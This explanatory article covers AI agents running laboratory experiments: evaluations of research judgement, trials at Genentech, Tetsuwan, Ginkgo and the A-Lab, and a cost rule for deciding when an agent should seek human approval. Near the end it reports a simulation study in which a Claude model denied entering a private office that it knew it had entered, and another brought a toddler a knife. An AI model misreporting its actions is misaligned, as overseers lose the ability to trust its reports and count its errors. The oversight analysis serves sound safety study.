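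The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model plays the Researcher. Human experts also played the Researcher, under the same limits of 40 hours on one AI chip and 120 hours overall, and nobody told the Coder whether its instructions came from a person or a model. The Researcher can't write experiment code or see the Coder's. So if one Researcher gets a better result than another, it probably chose better experiments or drew better conclusions from them.

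Jaffe and Sherburn measure the difference in computing time. If an expert needs 40 hours on the chip to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. They recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, gave each of eight machine learning problems to at least two of them, and kept the best human attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 on average, while the experts' runs cost about $9,100, mostly because of the experts' pay.

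Using a separate Coder could have handicapped the models by hiding details they needed. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself, and its efficiency hardly changed, going from 0.84 to 0.80 times the experts'. The comparison could still be biased because the Coder and the winning Researcher are both Claude models, and a Claude Coder may follow another Claude's instructions more easily than a person's.

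The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest ones measured early on how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to measure this variation. A check of 540 of the models' final entries found none with a component that was new to the literature, and the human entries had none either. Most of the good work, by both people and models, combined and adjusted known techniques.

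TasteVal also helps the Researcher a great deal by providing a problem that someone else has chosen and a quick, reliable score that shows whether each attempt is an improvement. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

Opus 4.8's performance depended heavily on the type of task. It came close to the best human attempts on TasteVal, but the agents that produced both rejected papers also ran on it. The most likely explanation is that an agent can use a score to see when an approach has stopped working, but has no such signal on an open question. The agents in the rejected projects had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they settled too early.

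Judging a proposal before anyone runs it is a separate skill. Anthropic's test of this skill, TASTE, consists of 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research, with experienced researchers' preferences between them. Although Anthropic looked for cases where people agree, it estimates that other researchers share those preferences only 77 percent of the time. A high score would also show only that a model agrees with experts, and the execution study showed that experts can badly misjudge an idea they have only read about.

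### Why the bench may be different

In machine learning research, agents working on open-ended questions can build and run experiments but make poor decisions about them. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that agents have good ideas but can't carry them out, which is now out of date in this field. On fixed problems with a clear score, the best model now chooses experiments more efficiently than experts do, and there may be little difference between how well agents choose experiments and how well they carry them out. In other sciences, agents still struggle to reproduce a complete result, even when the whole experiment is a simulation.

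None of these tests required an agent to handle physical objects. An agent repairing a crashed computer can try one fix after another, because a failed attempt usually leaves the original files intact. *PAPERBENCHX* depends on this, since its evaluators can restore a clean copy of the software and start again. Nobody can restore a sample after a robot has put acid in it. A high success rate in software may therefore include many small failures that would each have caused some loss in a laboratory. Laboratories also have mechanical faults that software does not.

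The speed of feedback also matters. Scoring a TasteVal attempt typically takes under ten minutes, so a Researcher can learn from many attempts. A biologist who waits three weeks for cells to grow has far fewer chances to correct a bad choice. At that pace, an agent that rarely repeats experiments could spend months pursuing a result that was only noise.

An agent's skill at choosing experiments might transfer to the laboratory more easily than its skill at running them, because a pipetting robot could replace the Coder. But the Researcher in TasteVal can usually trust the report it gets back. In a laboratory, a low reading in the last column of a plate might mean weak compounds or a clogged tip, and an agent that can't tell which will choose the wrong next experiment even if its scientific judgement is good.

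## How well do agents carry out physical laboratory work?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which an agent similarly misread a physical fault. The biotechnology company Genentech was one of several organisations trying out the Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic's specification for connecting agents to instruments. Genentech's researchers had asked Claude to automate a routine protein measurement. When bubbles formed in one of the liquids, Claude treated the error as a software bug and retried, which made more bubbles.

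### Bubbles in a protein solution

The BCA assay, which Genentech used, measures how much protein a sample contains. According to Opentrons, which makes pipetting robots, protein changes the copper in the test solution into a form that turns purple when it binds to a reagent called BCA. A plate reader then measures how much light the purple liquid absorbs. Researchers run known concentrations of albumin, a protein from cow's blood, alongside the samples for comparison. The result depends on accurate pipetting, because a well that receives too little sample looks the same as one whose sample contains too little protein.

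Claude used a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Its task was to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for an albumin solution, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, an account of the trials by the technology company noze. Buntz (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that Claude chose a speed, the machines moved the liquid, and Claude evaluated the result and adjusted. The goal was to match a transfer that a human expert had made on the same plate.

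Claude settled on flow rates of about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for albumin, and Genentech's automation experts considered both reasonable. The remaining error was about 11 times larger for albumin, the thicker liquid, than for water. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect the liquid.

Protein solutions foam easily because protein molecules gather where liquid meets air and strengthen the film around each bubble. A bubble in a pipette tip takes up space that liquid should fill, so the robot transfers too little. Bubbles can also cause the sensor to detect the liquid's surface at the wrong height, and they distort the plate reader's measurement. Mixing makes foaming worse because the robot repeatedly sucks liquid up and pushes it out. Agilent's *Assay development guidelines* warn against mixing in a well that the robot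 will draw from several times. The software may direct the robot to mix more liquid than the well still holds, which can introduce bubbles.

When the bubble error appeared, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings. Retrying often works with software, but here each attempt stirred the liquid and made it foamier. The researchers told Claude that the error had a physical cause and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Changing wells let the robot avoid the existing bubbles, and gentler mixing made new ones less likely. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and it went into reusable instructions for handling liquids.

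Claude's training text almost certainly included the fact that protein solutions foam, so its difficulty may have been in connecting that fact to an error code. Anthropic says that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, and that its physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. QuEra, which used Claude to stabilise a quantum computer's laser, also found that Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware.

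Anthropic's summary doesn't include how many times Claude retried or how many runs failed, so the trial shows one way an agent can go wrong at the bench, but not how often that happens. Claude was also able to apply a correction once it had one, which is encouraging for a laboratory with an expert nearby, but less so for one that runs overnight with no expert there.

### Evaporation at the edge of the plate

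Tetsuwan Scientific ran a much larger trial in which the robots followed their instructions, but people still drew wrong conclusions from the measurements. The company's ResearchOS software turns experiments written in ordinary language into code for laboratory machines. To do this well, it has to predict how precisely a robot will dispense a given liquid. Tetsuwan tried to improve those predictions with a series of pipetting experiments, using earlier results to guide later experiments.

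*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a post on the blog elmerdata.ai, compares Tetsuwan's report with Anthropic's summary. The robots dispensed liquid 9,143 times, covering 300 types of transfer and 1,508 measured conditions. According to Tetsuwan, about a third of the variation it had been measuring came from evaporation at the edges of the plates rather than from pipetting.

Wells at the edge of a plate generally lose more water to evaporation than wells in the middle, so even if a robot puts exactly the same amount into both, the amounts will differ by the time anyone measures them. Tetsuwan already knew about this effect but was surprised by its size. If Tetsuwan had missed the problem, ResearchOS's pipetting model would have been based partly on differences caused by evaporation.

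To correct for errors, Tetsuwan subtracted background readings, filled the wells to a constant volume beforehand, excluded bubbles from the analysis and randomised the order of the dispenses. If a robot always makes its smallest transfers first, those wells dry for the longest, and the effect of evaporation looks like an effect of transfer size. A random order spreads the drying across all the conditions. Tetsuwan says designing the experiments took more effort than building the model.

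The finished model predicted precision about 12 percent better than the manufacturer's datasheet. Tetsuwan reports that the model beat the datasheet in 33 of 45 test sessions, with a p-value of about 0.003. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the model and the datasheet were equally good. Anthropic's summary gives 31 of 45 and a p-value of about 0.001.

elmerdata.ai checked the arithmetic and found that Tetsuwan's two numbers are consistent. Anthropic's are not, since 31 wins should give a p-value of 0.008 in a one-sided test or 0.016 in a two-sided test. A one-sided test on 33 wins would give roughly 0.001, so Anthropic may have reported the correct p-value with the wrong number of wins. Either way, the model probably beat the datasheet.

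### The person missing from the summary

Accounts differ on who did the physical work, and this matters more than two test sessions. Tetsuwan also used its system to run qPCR, a method of copying and measuring DNA, for a study of pollution in a Californian creek. During the work, a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagent. According to Anthropic, the agent found a centrifuge on the laboratory network and sent it commands. Spinning the tube is a good remedy because it forces the liquid to the bottom and the bubbles out.

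Tetsuwan's account of the same recovery includes a human operator. The centrifuge was out of the robot's reach, so the system sent a Slack message asking the operator to carry the sealed plate to it. After the spin, the system sent another message asking the operator to carry the plate back. Both accounts can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's might not realize that the recovery needed a person in the laboratory to move the plate.

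The Tetsuwan system recognised bubbles as a physical problem, which Claude had failed to do at Genentech. The camera may explain the difference, since bubbles are easier to identify in a picture than from an error code. But the two trials also differed in their other equipment and their tasks, so comparing them can't show whether the camera was the reason.

The University of Washington also had an agent watch qPCR. According to Anthropic's summary, the agent halts the procedure at the right moment. According to elmerdata.ai, the agent recognises the pattern in the data and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher says stop, the agent ends the reaction and has the instrument hold the sample at 4 °C. Because the researcher decides whether to stop, the trial is not evidence that the agent can be trusted to make that decision alone.

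These omissions make it hard to compare trials. One laboratory may call a run autonomous because the agent chose every step, even though a person moved the plates. Another may use the word only if nobody entered the room. elmerdata.ai calls for reports that include every trial, the types of failure and how much human help each run needed. None of the public summaries of the Genentech or Tetsuwan trials includes all of this.

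### Thirty-six thousand reactions

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks tested an agent on a larger scale in the 2026 campaign that cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. The campaign used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. A researcher mixes cellular machinery with other ingredients in a small well, and the choice of ingredients affects the protein's yield and cost. There are far too many possible mixtures to test them all.

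OpenAI's agent chose the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots made and tested them. Scientific American reports that the campaign covered more than 36,000 unique reactions over several rounds, and that the saving was relative to a published benchmark. Ginkgo's equipment is a set of carts with robotic arms and barcode scanners. Staff can rearrange the carts and program them to pass plates between instruments. Each plate holds 384 samples, so the reactions would fill at least 94 plates.

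The campaign is good evidence that an agent can choose useful experiments when robots return real measurements. It is weaker evidence of how well the agent handles equipment, because Ginkgo had spent years making its robots reliable before the agent used them. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, felt that the models had shown they were competent experimentalists, but he has a commercial interest because he sells automated laboratories.

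A search for a cheaper mixture can tolerate many laboratory errors. If the robots had botched 1 percent of the reactions, about 360 results would have been wrong, but the agent could have repeated the most promising mixtures to check them. A laboratory with only one tube of a patient's tissue can't count on being able to repeat a failed test. Scientific American doesn't report how many reactions failed, or how often people loaded reagents, cleared jams or repaired a protocol, so the total of 36,000 reactions doesn't show how long the laboratory could run by itself.

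The model also wrote laboratory notebook entries. Reshma Shetty, another Ginkgo co-founder, told Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, that first seeing one was the "really wild moment". Such entries are useful, but they record the model's interpretation of what happened, which can be wrong. At Genentech, for example, an entry written before the researchers stepped in might have described a software bug. Someone checking the work later would also need the instrument's logs and, ideally, a picture of the well.

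### An agent at an X-ray facility

Arun Bansil and his team at Northeastern University developed the AI X-ray scientist with SLAC, a US national laboratory with powerful X-ray sources. The system, described in the July 2026 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, can set up an experiment, run it and change its approach along the way, according to *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026). People are meant to concentrate on the larger scientific questions.

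Northeastern's announcement calls the system a first step towards self-driving laboratories, and doesn't report how many experiments it ran, how many failed or how often people intervened. The announcement is evidence that an agent can run an X-ray experiment, but not of how reliably it can do so. Success with X-rays would also carry over only partly to pipetting, where dispensing the wrong liquid changes the sample. An agent that points a detector in the wrong direction can often move it back and measure again, losing some instrument time.

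### What went wrong at the A-Lab

Berkeley's A-Lab has been running for about three years, much longer than any of these trials, so problems have had more time to appear. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button. The lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American. A custom AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round, while people improve the machines and set the direction of the research.

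When a rack jams overnight, the robots may still need the graduate student's help. This limits the laboratory's autonomy, but stopping is often the right response. A robot that stops at a jam loses a few hours, but if it kept pushing, as Claude kept mixing the albumin, it might also break the rack. The student also needs to know something about the machines, since a camera can show a tilted crucible but not what tilted it.

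In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) recount a dispute over the A-Lab's 2023 paper. The laboratory claimed to have made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, with a success rate of 71 percent. Those figures imply about 58 targets and 17 failures. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the claims on X. He and Leslie Schoop then reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was truly new.

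The A-Lab identified its products mainly by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms in a powder and produce a pattern of peaks, which software compares with the patterns expected from possible compounds. Similar structures can produce very similar patterns. For example, if two metals in a known compound swap places at random, the pattern may closely resemble that of a supposedly new compound in which each metal has a fixed place. Software that considers only the fixed arrangement can report a discovery when the robots have made a known compound.

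Palgrave and Schoop questioned the laboratory's identification of the powders. They gave no reason to think that the robots had mixed the wrong ingredients or set an oven to the wrong temperature. But their criticism did undermine the 71 percent success rate, because the laboratory counted a success when its analysis found the intended compound. Errors in that analysis could make the count wrong even if the robots had worked well.

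*Nature* later published a formal correction in which the researchers revised the paper's status and acknowledged its limitations, according to da Silva and colleagues. Neither their article nor *Scientific American*'s, both from June 2026, mentions a retraction. Researchers at the A-Lab currently see only the ingredients and the final product, but the lab is installing a furnace system that will track reactions as they happen. This should help them understand how a compound forms, though someone will still have to decide whether it is new.

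### Which failures could an approver have caught?

These trials had four types of failure, and a person approving each command would have had a good chance of catching only one type.

| Type of failure | Example | Could someone approving each command have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physical diagnosis | Claude retries in a foaming well | Yes, with the right expertise and a view of the well |
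| Mechanical fault | A rack jams at the A-Lab | Rarely, because the command was correct |
| Invalid measurement | Evaporation looks like pipetting error at Tetsuwan | No, but someone reviewing the plate layout might have |
| Wrong conclusion | The A-Lab reports known compounds as new | No, because it arose in the analysis |

At Genentech, the agent's mistake was visible in its next request, which was to draw from the same well again. A chemist who saw that request beside the bubble error could have refused it and suggested a clean well. The request alone would have been less useful, because retrying at a lower speed looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know about the foam. Spotting the mistake would also take experience with protein solutions. Da Silva and colleagues worry that young scientists who train in automated laboratories won't develop this feel for materials and instruments, and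 such scientists might approve the retry that Claude proposed.

Mechanical faults mostly happen after approval, so reading the command more carefully doesn't prevent them. "Move the rack to the oven" is the right command even if the rack then jams. A person might notice a fault that already exists, such as a missing plate, if the approval screen includes a camera image. Otherwise the laboratory needs sensors that detect the fault and software that stops the robot.

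Checking each command, however carefully, would not have caught Tetsuwan's evaporation problem, because the problem lay in the arrangement of the whole experiment and every individual dispense would have looked correct. Approving all 9,143 dispenses at ten seconds each would also have taken more than 25 hours. A specialist who saw the plate layout and the order of dispensing before the work began could have asked about edge wells in a minute or two.

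Agents can catch some invalid measurements themselves. An agent at Carnegie Mellon University rejected a poor curve and reran the experiment with a lower top concentration. The failure was visible because the readings had reached their maximum and the curve no longer fitted the data. Evaporation, however, can produce plausible numbers and a smooth pattern, so neither a person nor an agent has an obvious reason to look for a problem.

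Good measurements can still lead to a wrong conclusion. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google system that screened molecules for one that would recognise a target. The system seemed to have found an improvement, until researchers compared the molecule with controls and saw that it didn't really recognise the target. Someone reviewing the plan could have asked for those controls before the first run. At the A-Lab, the remedy was to have an expert read the X-ray data, and a person approving every oven temperature would have had no reason to stop the robots.

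## Which steps should need approval?

Somebody has to decide which steps in a laboratory are worth interrupting a person to approve. If a person had to approve every command, they would mostly see requests like Tetsuwan's 9,143 dispenses, each correct by itself and tedious to read, but with no approvals at all, an agent could keep stirring a foaming well all night. The usual criteria are individually sensible but often conflict, and it helps to compare the burden of each request with the loss it might prevent.

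### Criteria that conflict

Whether a step needs approval should depend on how much harm it could do as well as whether it can be reversed. Most people start with reversibility, because a robot arm that goes to the wrong shelf can come back, but a plate in the waste bin is usually gone for good. A pipetting robot can't undo throwing away a used tip either, but it discards hundreds a day and nobody wants to approve each one. Opening a gas valve is easy to reverse, but the gas may poison someone before the valve is closed.

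The severity of a mistake can depend on facts that aren't in the command. A robot receives the same instruction whether it is moving fifty microlitres of salt solution, which costs almost nothing, or fifty microlitres of a patient's blood, which may be all there is. Severity also depends on scale. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) describe biological processes that scientists develop in flasks of 1 to 250 millilitres and manufacturers run in tanks of up to 200,000 litres. They expect safety and regulation to restrict autonomy more tightly in the tanks, where one wrong temperature could spoil an entire batch.

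Some of an agent's actions can affect people outside the laboratory, who never agreed to the experiment. An agent might order DNA, send a collaborator's data to the wrong address or pour waste down a drain. Helleckes and colleagues describe two extreme cases, in which an unattended laboratory makes a virus more dangerous or produces a controlled drug. They consider both unlikely but think laboratories must guard against them.

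A departure from an approved protocol is a different kind of warning. It suggests that an error is more likely, since somebody has checked the protocol and others have probably run it many times, but it doesn't indicate how bad the error would be. A familiar protocol can also be wrong for a new sample, and a departure can be the safer choice. At Genentech, moving to a clean well was a departure, but it was the right way to stop making bubbles. An agent that needed approval for every departure would have had to ask first.

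It also matters whether anyone would notice an error in time to limit the damage. A camera may detect a spill within seconds, but an incubator set two degrees too warm may go unnoticed until the cells fail to grow three weeks later. Helleckes and colleagues recommend that the software require a human check whenever a measurement falls outside its expected range. This catches only errors that push a measurement out of range, so it would miss ones like Tetsuwan's evaporation.

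The hardest conflicts arise when waiting does harm. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends a safe fallback for requests that nobody answers, which usually means blocking the action. Blocking is fine for a bank transfer because the money stays where it is, but cells on a robot's deck keep drying while the agent waits. The laboratory therefore has to choose the fallback before the run, such as returning the plate to the incubator.

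### Why "read" does not mean harmless

An easier way to sort commands, common in software, is by whether they read or write. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard reduces the operation of any device to simple commands such as "read", for example to get a temperature, and "write", to set one. AWS's baseline lets read-only operations proceed without a reviewer and requires at least one for anything that writes. This division makes sense for a database, because reading a record doesn't change it.

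Reading a sample often changes it. Checking a thermometer that is already running has no effect, but an instrument that reads fluorescence has to shine light on the sample, and each exposure destroys some of the dye, which is called bleaching. A mass spectrometer uses up the material it measures. As elmerdata.ai argues, a laboratory needs to classify a command by its physical effect, whatever its label.

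Limits on the instrument solve part of this problem. Virginie Ruetten, who images zebrafish at the Janelia Research Campus, notes that the standard's device limits keep an agent from accidentally bleaching a sample with too much laser power. But limiting the power doesn't limit the total dose of light. A hundred permitted exposures may bleach a specimen as much as a single exposure that is too bright, and each would be labeled "read".

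The "write" label can also overstate risk. Adjusting the brightness of a monitoring camera is a write, but nobody needs to approve it. The same command can be trivial or dangerous depending on its value. For example, setting the temperature to 40 °C is routine, but setting it to 400 °C may start a fire.

The Model Hardware Standard lets an agent combine commands for several devices in a script and run it with one line. After learning to align a laser, Claude wrote a script that could run the whole alignment as a single command. A person who sees only "run alignment" can't tell which devices will move or how far. A sensible precaution is to consider a script as risky as the riskiest command it could send until someone has read it.

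AWS advises developers to use fixed rules to decide which steps need approval, rather than a language model that has read the same material as the agent. A misleading document could cause that model to classify a risky request as safe. In a laboratory, someone would have to write down what each command does to each type of sample and at which values it becomes dangerous. This is tedious, but most of it has to be done only once per instrument.

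### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an agent is about to take a step that is worth B dollars if it is correct. Let p be the chance that the step is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong step goes ahead. A reviewer has a chance d of catching a wrong step and a chance f of refusing a correct one. The review costs c, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

If the agent acts without asking, the step is worth on average:

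(1 − p)·B − p·L

If it asks first, some good steps don't happen, some losses don't either, and the laboratory pays for the review:

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − d)·L − c

Review pays when the second amount is larger than the first, which simplifies to:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the average loss the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the average value of the good steps the reviewer blocks. Departing from a protocol usually raises p. Irreversibility, severity, scarce samples and effects on outsiders raise L. An error that nobody notices also raises L, because the damage keeps growing.

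The chance that a reviewer catches an error, d, depends on the step as well as the reviewer. Somebody approving one of Tetsuwan's dispenses had almost no chance of detecting evaporation at the edge of the plate. When d is near zero, review is worth almost nothing no matter how large the loss, so a laboratory has to prevent that kind of error in another way.

Here are two examples with illustrative numbers, assuming for simplicity that the reviewer never refuses a good step.

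In the first case, an agent wants to discard a plate and rerun the experiment. Suppose that 10 percent of these decisions are wrong, that a reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors, and that each error wastes $300 of samples and reagents. Review then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.70 × $300, or $21, per decision. During the day, it might cost $5 of a reviewer's time, so the agent should ask. Overnight, waiting for review might leave the equipment idle for eight hours at $40 an hour, or $320, so the agent should go ahead.

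In the second case, the agent wants to heat an oxidiser, a chemical that can make other materials burn fiercely, beyond its approved temperature range. Suppose the chance of error is only 1 percent but an accident would cost $200,000. With the same reviewer, review is worth 0.01 × 0.7 × $200,000, or $1,400. That is more than the $320 of idle time, so the agent should ask even if it has to wait until morning.

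| Step | Value of review | Cost by day | Cost overnight | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard and rerun a plate | $21 | $5 | $320 | By day only |
| Heat an oxidiser outside its range | $1,400 | $5 | $320 | Always |

Mistaken refusals can make daytime review of the plate cost more than it is worth. If a good rerun is worth $200 and the reviewer wrongly refuses one in ten good reruns, those refusals cost an average of $18 per review. Adding $5 for the reviewer's time brings the total to $23, slightly more than the $21 that review is worth.

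Whether an agent should stop for approval overnight depends on whether the equipment would stand idle. If the agent can refrigerate the plate and start another experiment, waiting wastes far less time and asking may be worthwhile. In QuEra's laser experiments, noze reports, Claude often stopped for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments then sat paused all night. QuEra still preferred an agent that was too cautious to one that was not cautious enough, which is reasonable when the agent controls roughly $700,000 of precision equipment.

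### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule compares asking with acting alone, but the agent could also drop the idea. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, included all three choices in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, and from these values he derived two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked the user between the two, and went ahead with the scheduling above the upper one.

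Horvitz's reasoning about uncertainty over what a user wants also works when p is the chance that a step is wrong. Suppose the plate example happens during the day, a good rerun is worth $200, and the reviewer never refuses a good rerun. If p is below about 2 percent, the agent should rerun the plate without asking, because review would prevent less than $5 of loss. If p is above about 67 percent, the agent should drop the idea, which is too likely to be wrong to be worth a reviewer's time. Between those figures, the agent should ask. Overnight, asking costs too much at any value of p, so the agent should rerun the plate if p is below 40 percent and otherwise move on to the next job.

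The answer for the oxidiser changes once forbidding the step is an option. The reviewer misses 30 percent of errors, so the average loss after review is still 0.01 × 0.3 × $200,000, or $600. Unless the experiment is worth more than about $611 by day, the laboratory should forbid the step rather than require approval, even if review prevents far more loss than it costs.

If the agent does nothing, a person may do the step by hand instead. elmerdata.ai makes the fair point that the alternative to an imperfect agent is the laboratory as it currently works, including plate changes at four in the morning. A tired student can also make mistakes but does not have to wait for approval.

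### What the rule leaves out

The rule requires a price for every loss, and people reasonably resist putting one on an injury. Governments do put a value on preventing a death when they decide which roads get safety barriers. If a laboratory valued preventing a death at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would justify spending only $7 on review by a person who catches 70 percent of errors. If review cost more than that, the rule would let the agent take the risk overnight without asking, though the people exposed to it, such as cleaners arriving in the morning, might object. A laboratory could instead require approval for any step with a realistic chance of injuring someone, and use the calculation only where the possible losses are time, money and replaceable materials.

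Nobody knows p very well either. Helleckes and colleagues note that it remains unclear how often AI tools for designing and running protocols fail, and how much oversight they need. In the oxidiser example, asking overnight stops being worthwhile if the chance of error is below about 1 in 440. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a laboratory would need about 1,300 such heatings without an error to be reasonably confident that the true rate was that low. Few laboratories will collect that much evidence about one dangerous step, so most will have to guess p, and a high guess is safer than a low one.

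Testing the agent with written questions could make the guess for p too low. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first in text and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30 percent isn't an estimate of the rate in a home. But the gap between the text and robot results is a good reason not to estimate p by asking an agent what it would do with an oxidiser.

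An agent's account of its actions may also be unreliable. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. A laboratory that relies on its agent's reports to count errors could therefore miss some.

Errors also tend to repeat. An agent that misreads foam as a software bug will probably misread it on the next plate too. Suppose an agent plans 40 similar reruns overnight and there is a 10 percent chance that it is wrong about all of them. The possible loss is 40 times $300, or $12,000, and a review before the first rerun is worth $840. That justifies waiting until morning, even though the value of reviewing a single rerun would not. An agent should therefore ask the first time it faces a new kind of decision, because one answer can prevent a whole series of mistakes.

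Approvals also affect each other because someone who has clicked "yes" 50 times may read the next request less carefully. AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamp approvals. Even a trivial question can therefore lower the rule's d for all the others, on top of the few seconds it takes to answer.

The person who puts a value on a loss may not be the one who suffers it. A laboratory manager might value the last of a patient's tissue at what it cost to collect, when it might be the patient's only chance of a diagnosis. The manager, who pays for idle equipment, also saves money by having the agent wake a graduate student at three in the morning, but doesn't bear the student's loss of sleep. When a loss falls on someone else, that person or a representative should help decide what the agent may do alone, although the law sometimes determines this.

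### Two laboratories, two choices

Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington both tried the Model Hardware Standard, and their agents had quite different permissions.

The Carnegie Mellon team automated a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. The agent operated a pipetting robot, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras through three computers with incompatible software. The plate reader worked only through on-screen windows and buttons. Connecting the equipment and producing a finished curve took about eight hours, whereas a supplier would normally need several weeks to set up such a system.

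Before the experiment, the team deliberately created six faults: they removed a plate, rotated a plate, made the reader busy, disconnected a camera, made a device unreachable and activated the emergency stop. Each time, the system blocked the work before anything moved. noze calls this the only published evidence of safe behaviour in the trials. Six successes are encouraging, but a system that caught only 61 percent of faults would have about a 5 percent chance of catching six in a row. All six faults also concerned whether the equipment was ready. None tested whether the agent would stay within its permission, for example by giving it a reason to use more plates than it should.

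The agent then ran the dilutions, with a coloured dye in place of a drug. The readings reached their maximum at the highest concentrations, and the curve's R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, fell below 0.9. The agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. The second curve fitted well, and the agent accepted it. According to elmerdata.ai, the team reported that no person was involved at any point.

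The agent acted within its authority, because the team had designed it to judge the curve and adjust the range. That was probably a sensible choice with a cheap dye, since a wrong decision would have wasted little more than a plate. But elmerdata.ai points out that the agent had three separate permissions: to judge whether a measurement was good enough, to use another plate, and to change the experiment. The published account doesn't explain who set the limits on each permission or when the agent would have had to ask for approval.

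Those limits would matter much more with a real drug. A curve may flatten at high concentrations because the detector has reached its maximum, as can happen with a strong dye, or because the drug has reached its full effect. Chemists often need to see that full effect to work out how potent the drug is, so an agent that halved the top concentration to get a neater curve could cut off the most useful part. Under the check that Helleckes and colleagues recommend, a poor fit would have been a reason to call a person.

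The agent also didn't need to discard the first plate immediately. It could have stored that plate, run the second and left the disposal for someone to approve in the morning. If the rerun turned out to be a mistake, the laboratory could have gone back to the original, provided the samples had kept. Separating the permanent part of a step from the rest lowers L, and often takes only shelf space.

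At the University of Washington, doctoral student Zihao Song's qPCR agent has to ask him before it ends the DNA-copying reaction. It has much less freedom than Carnegie Mellon's agent.

The agent does the tedious job of watching the curve, and Song decides whether to stop the reaction. He can answer easily because the only choices are "stop" and "continue", and the curve gives him most of the evidence. But the reaction presumably continues while the agent waits, so not replying has the same effect as answering "continue". A cycle of copying takes only a minute or two, so a late answer could miss the right moment to stop. If Song wanted to sleep through a run, he would need to tell the agent in advance what to do when he doesn't reply.

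Carnegie Mellon's agent threw away a plate and changed an experiment without asking, while Washington's had to ask before ending a reaction. Judged by reversibility alone, these permissions seem to be the wrong way round. The difference might be due to the value of the samples, since Carnegie Mellon was using a dye, or to how easily Song could be reached, or to what each team wanted to demonstrate. The Model Hardware Standard allowed both arrangements and left the choice to the people using it.

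### Which steps an agent could take alone

The classifications below apply the criteria and the rule to an ordinary research laboratory where the equipment is working and the agent has already run the approved protocol successfully. A laboratory with rarer samples or more dangerous chemicals should require approval more often.

| Step | What matters most | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a temperature sensor that is already running | Nothing changes | No |
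| Measure a stable plate again | It takes a few minutes of instrument time | No, unless someone has booked the instrument |
| Photograph a light-sensitive specimen | Each exposure causes some damage | Only beyond an agreed total dose of light |
| Dispense a cheap reagent by an approved protocol | A reviewer is unlikely to spot an error in one dispense | No |
| Rerun an experiment on a fresh plate and keep the old one | It uses replaceable materials | Only beyond an agreed number of plates |
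| Discard a plate of samples | Nobody can undo it, but storage is cheap | Yes, and store the plate until someone answers |
| Change the concentrations during an experiment | The new results may not be comparable with the old ones | Yes, unless a person has approved the range |
| Stop a DNA-copying reaction | Waiting too long can also spoil the result | Yes, with an agreed action if nobody answers |
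| Use the last of a patient's sample | The loss is permanent and falls on the patient | Always |
| Order DNA or send material to another laboratory | The effects reach outsiders | Always |
| Heat an oxidiser outside its approved range | An error could injure someone | Always, and the laboratory may prefer to forbid it |

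## How does approving a whole campaign work in practice?

Many of these permissions depend on limits that a person sets beforehand, such as a number of plates or a range of concentrations. Campaign approval sets all the limits in one decision. Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto used this approach in a trial published in November 2026, in which an agent ran a chemical analyser for hours at a time without asking anyone.

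### Twenty-eight small reactions

The aim was to find the best way to make a dye. Two molecules of p-toluidine, the starting material, can join through a pair of nitrogen atoms to form the dye, but they need an oxidant. The wrong oxidant, or the wrong amount, turns the p-toluidine into something else. A well may therefore contain hardly any dye even after all the p-toluidine has reacted.

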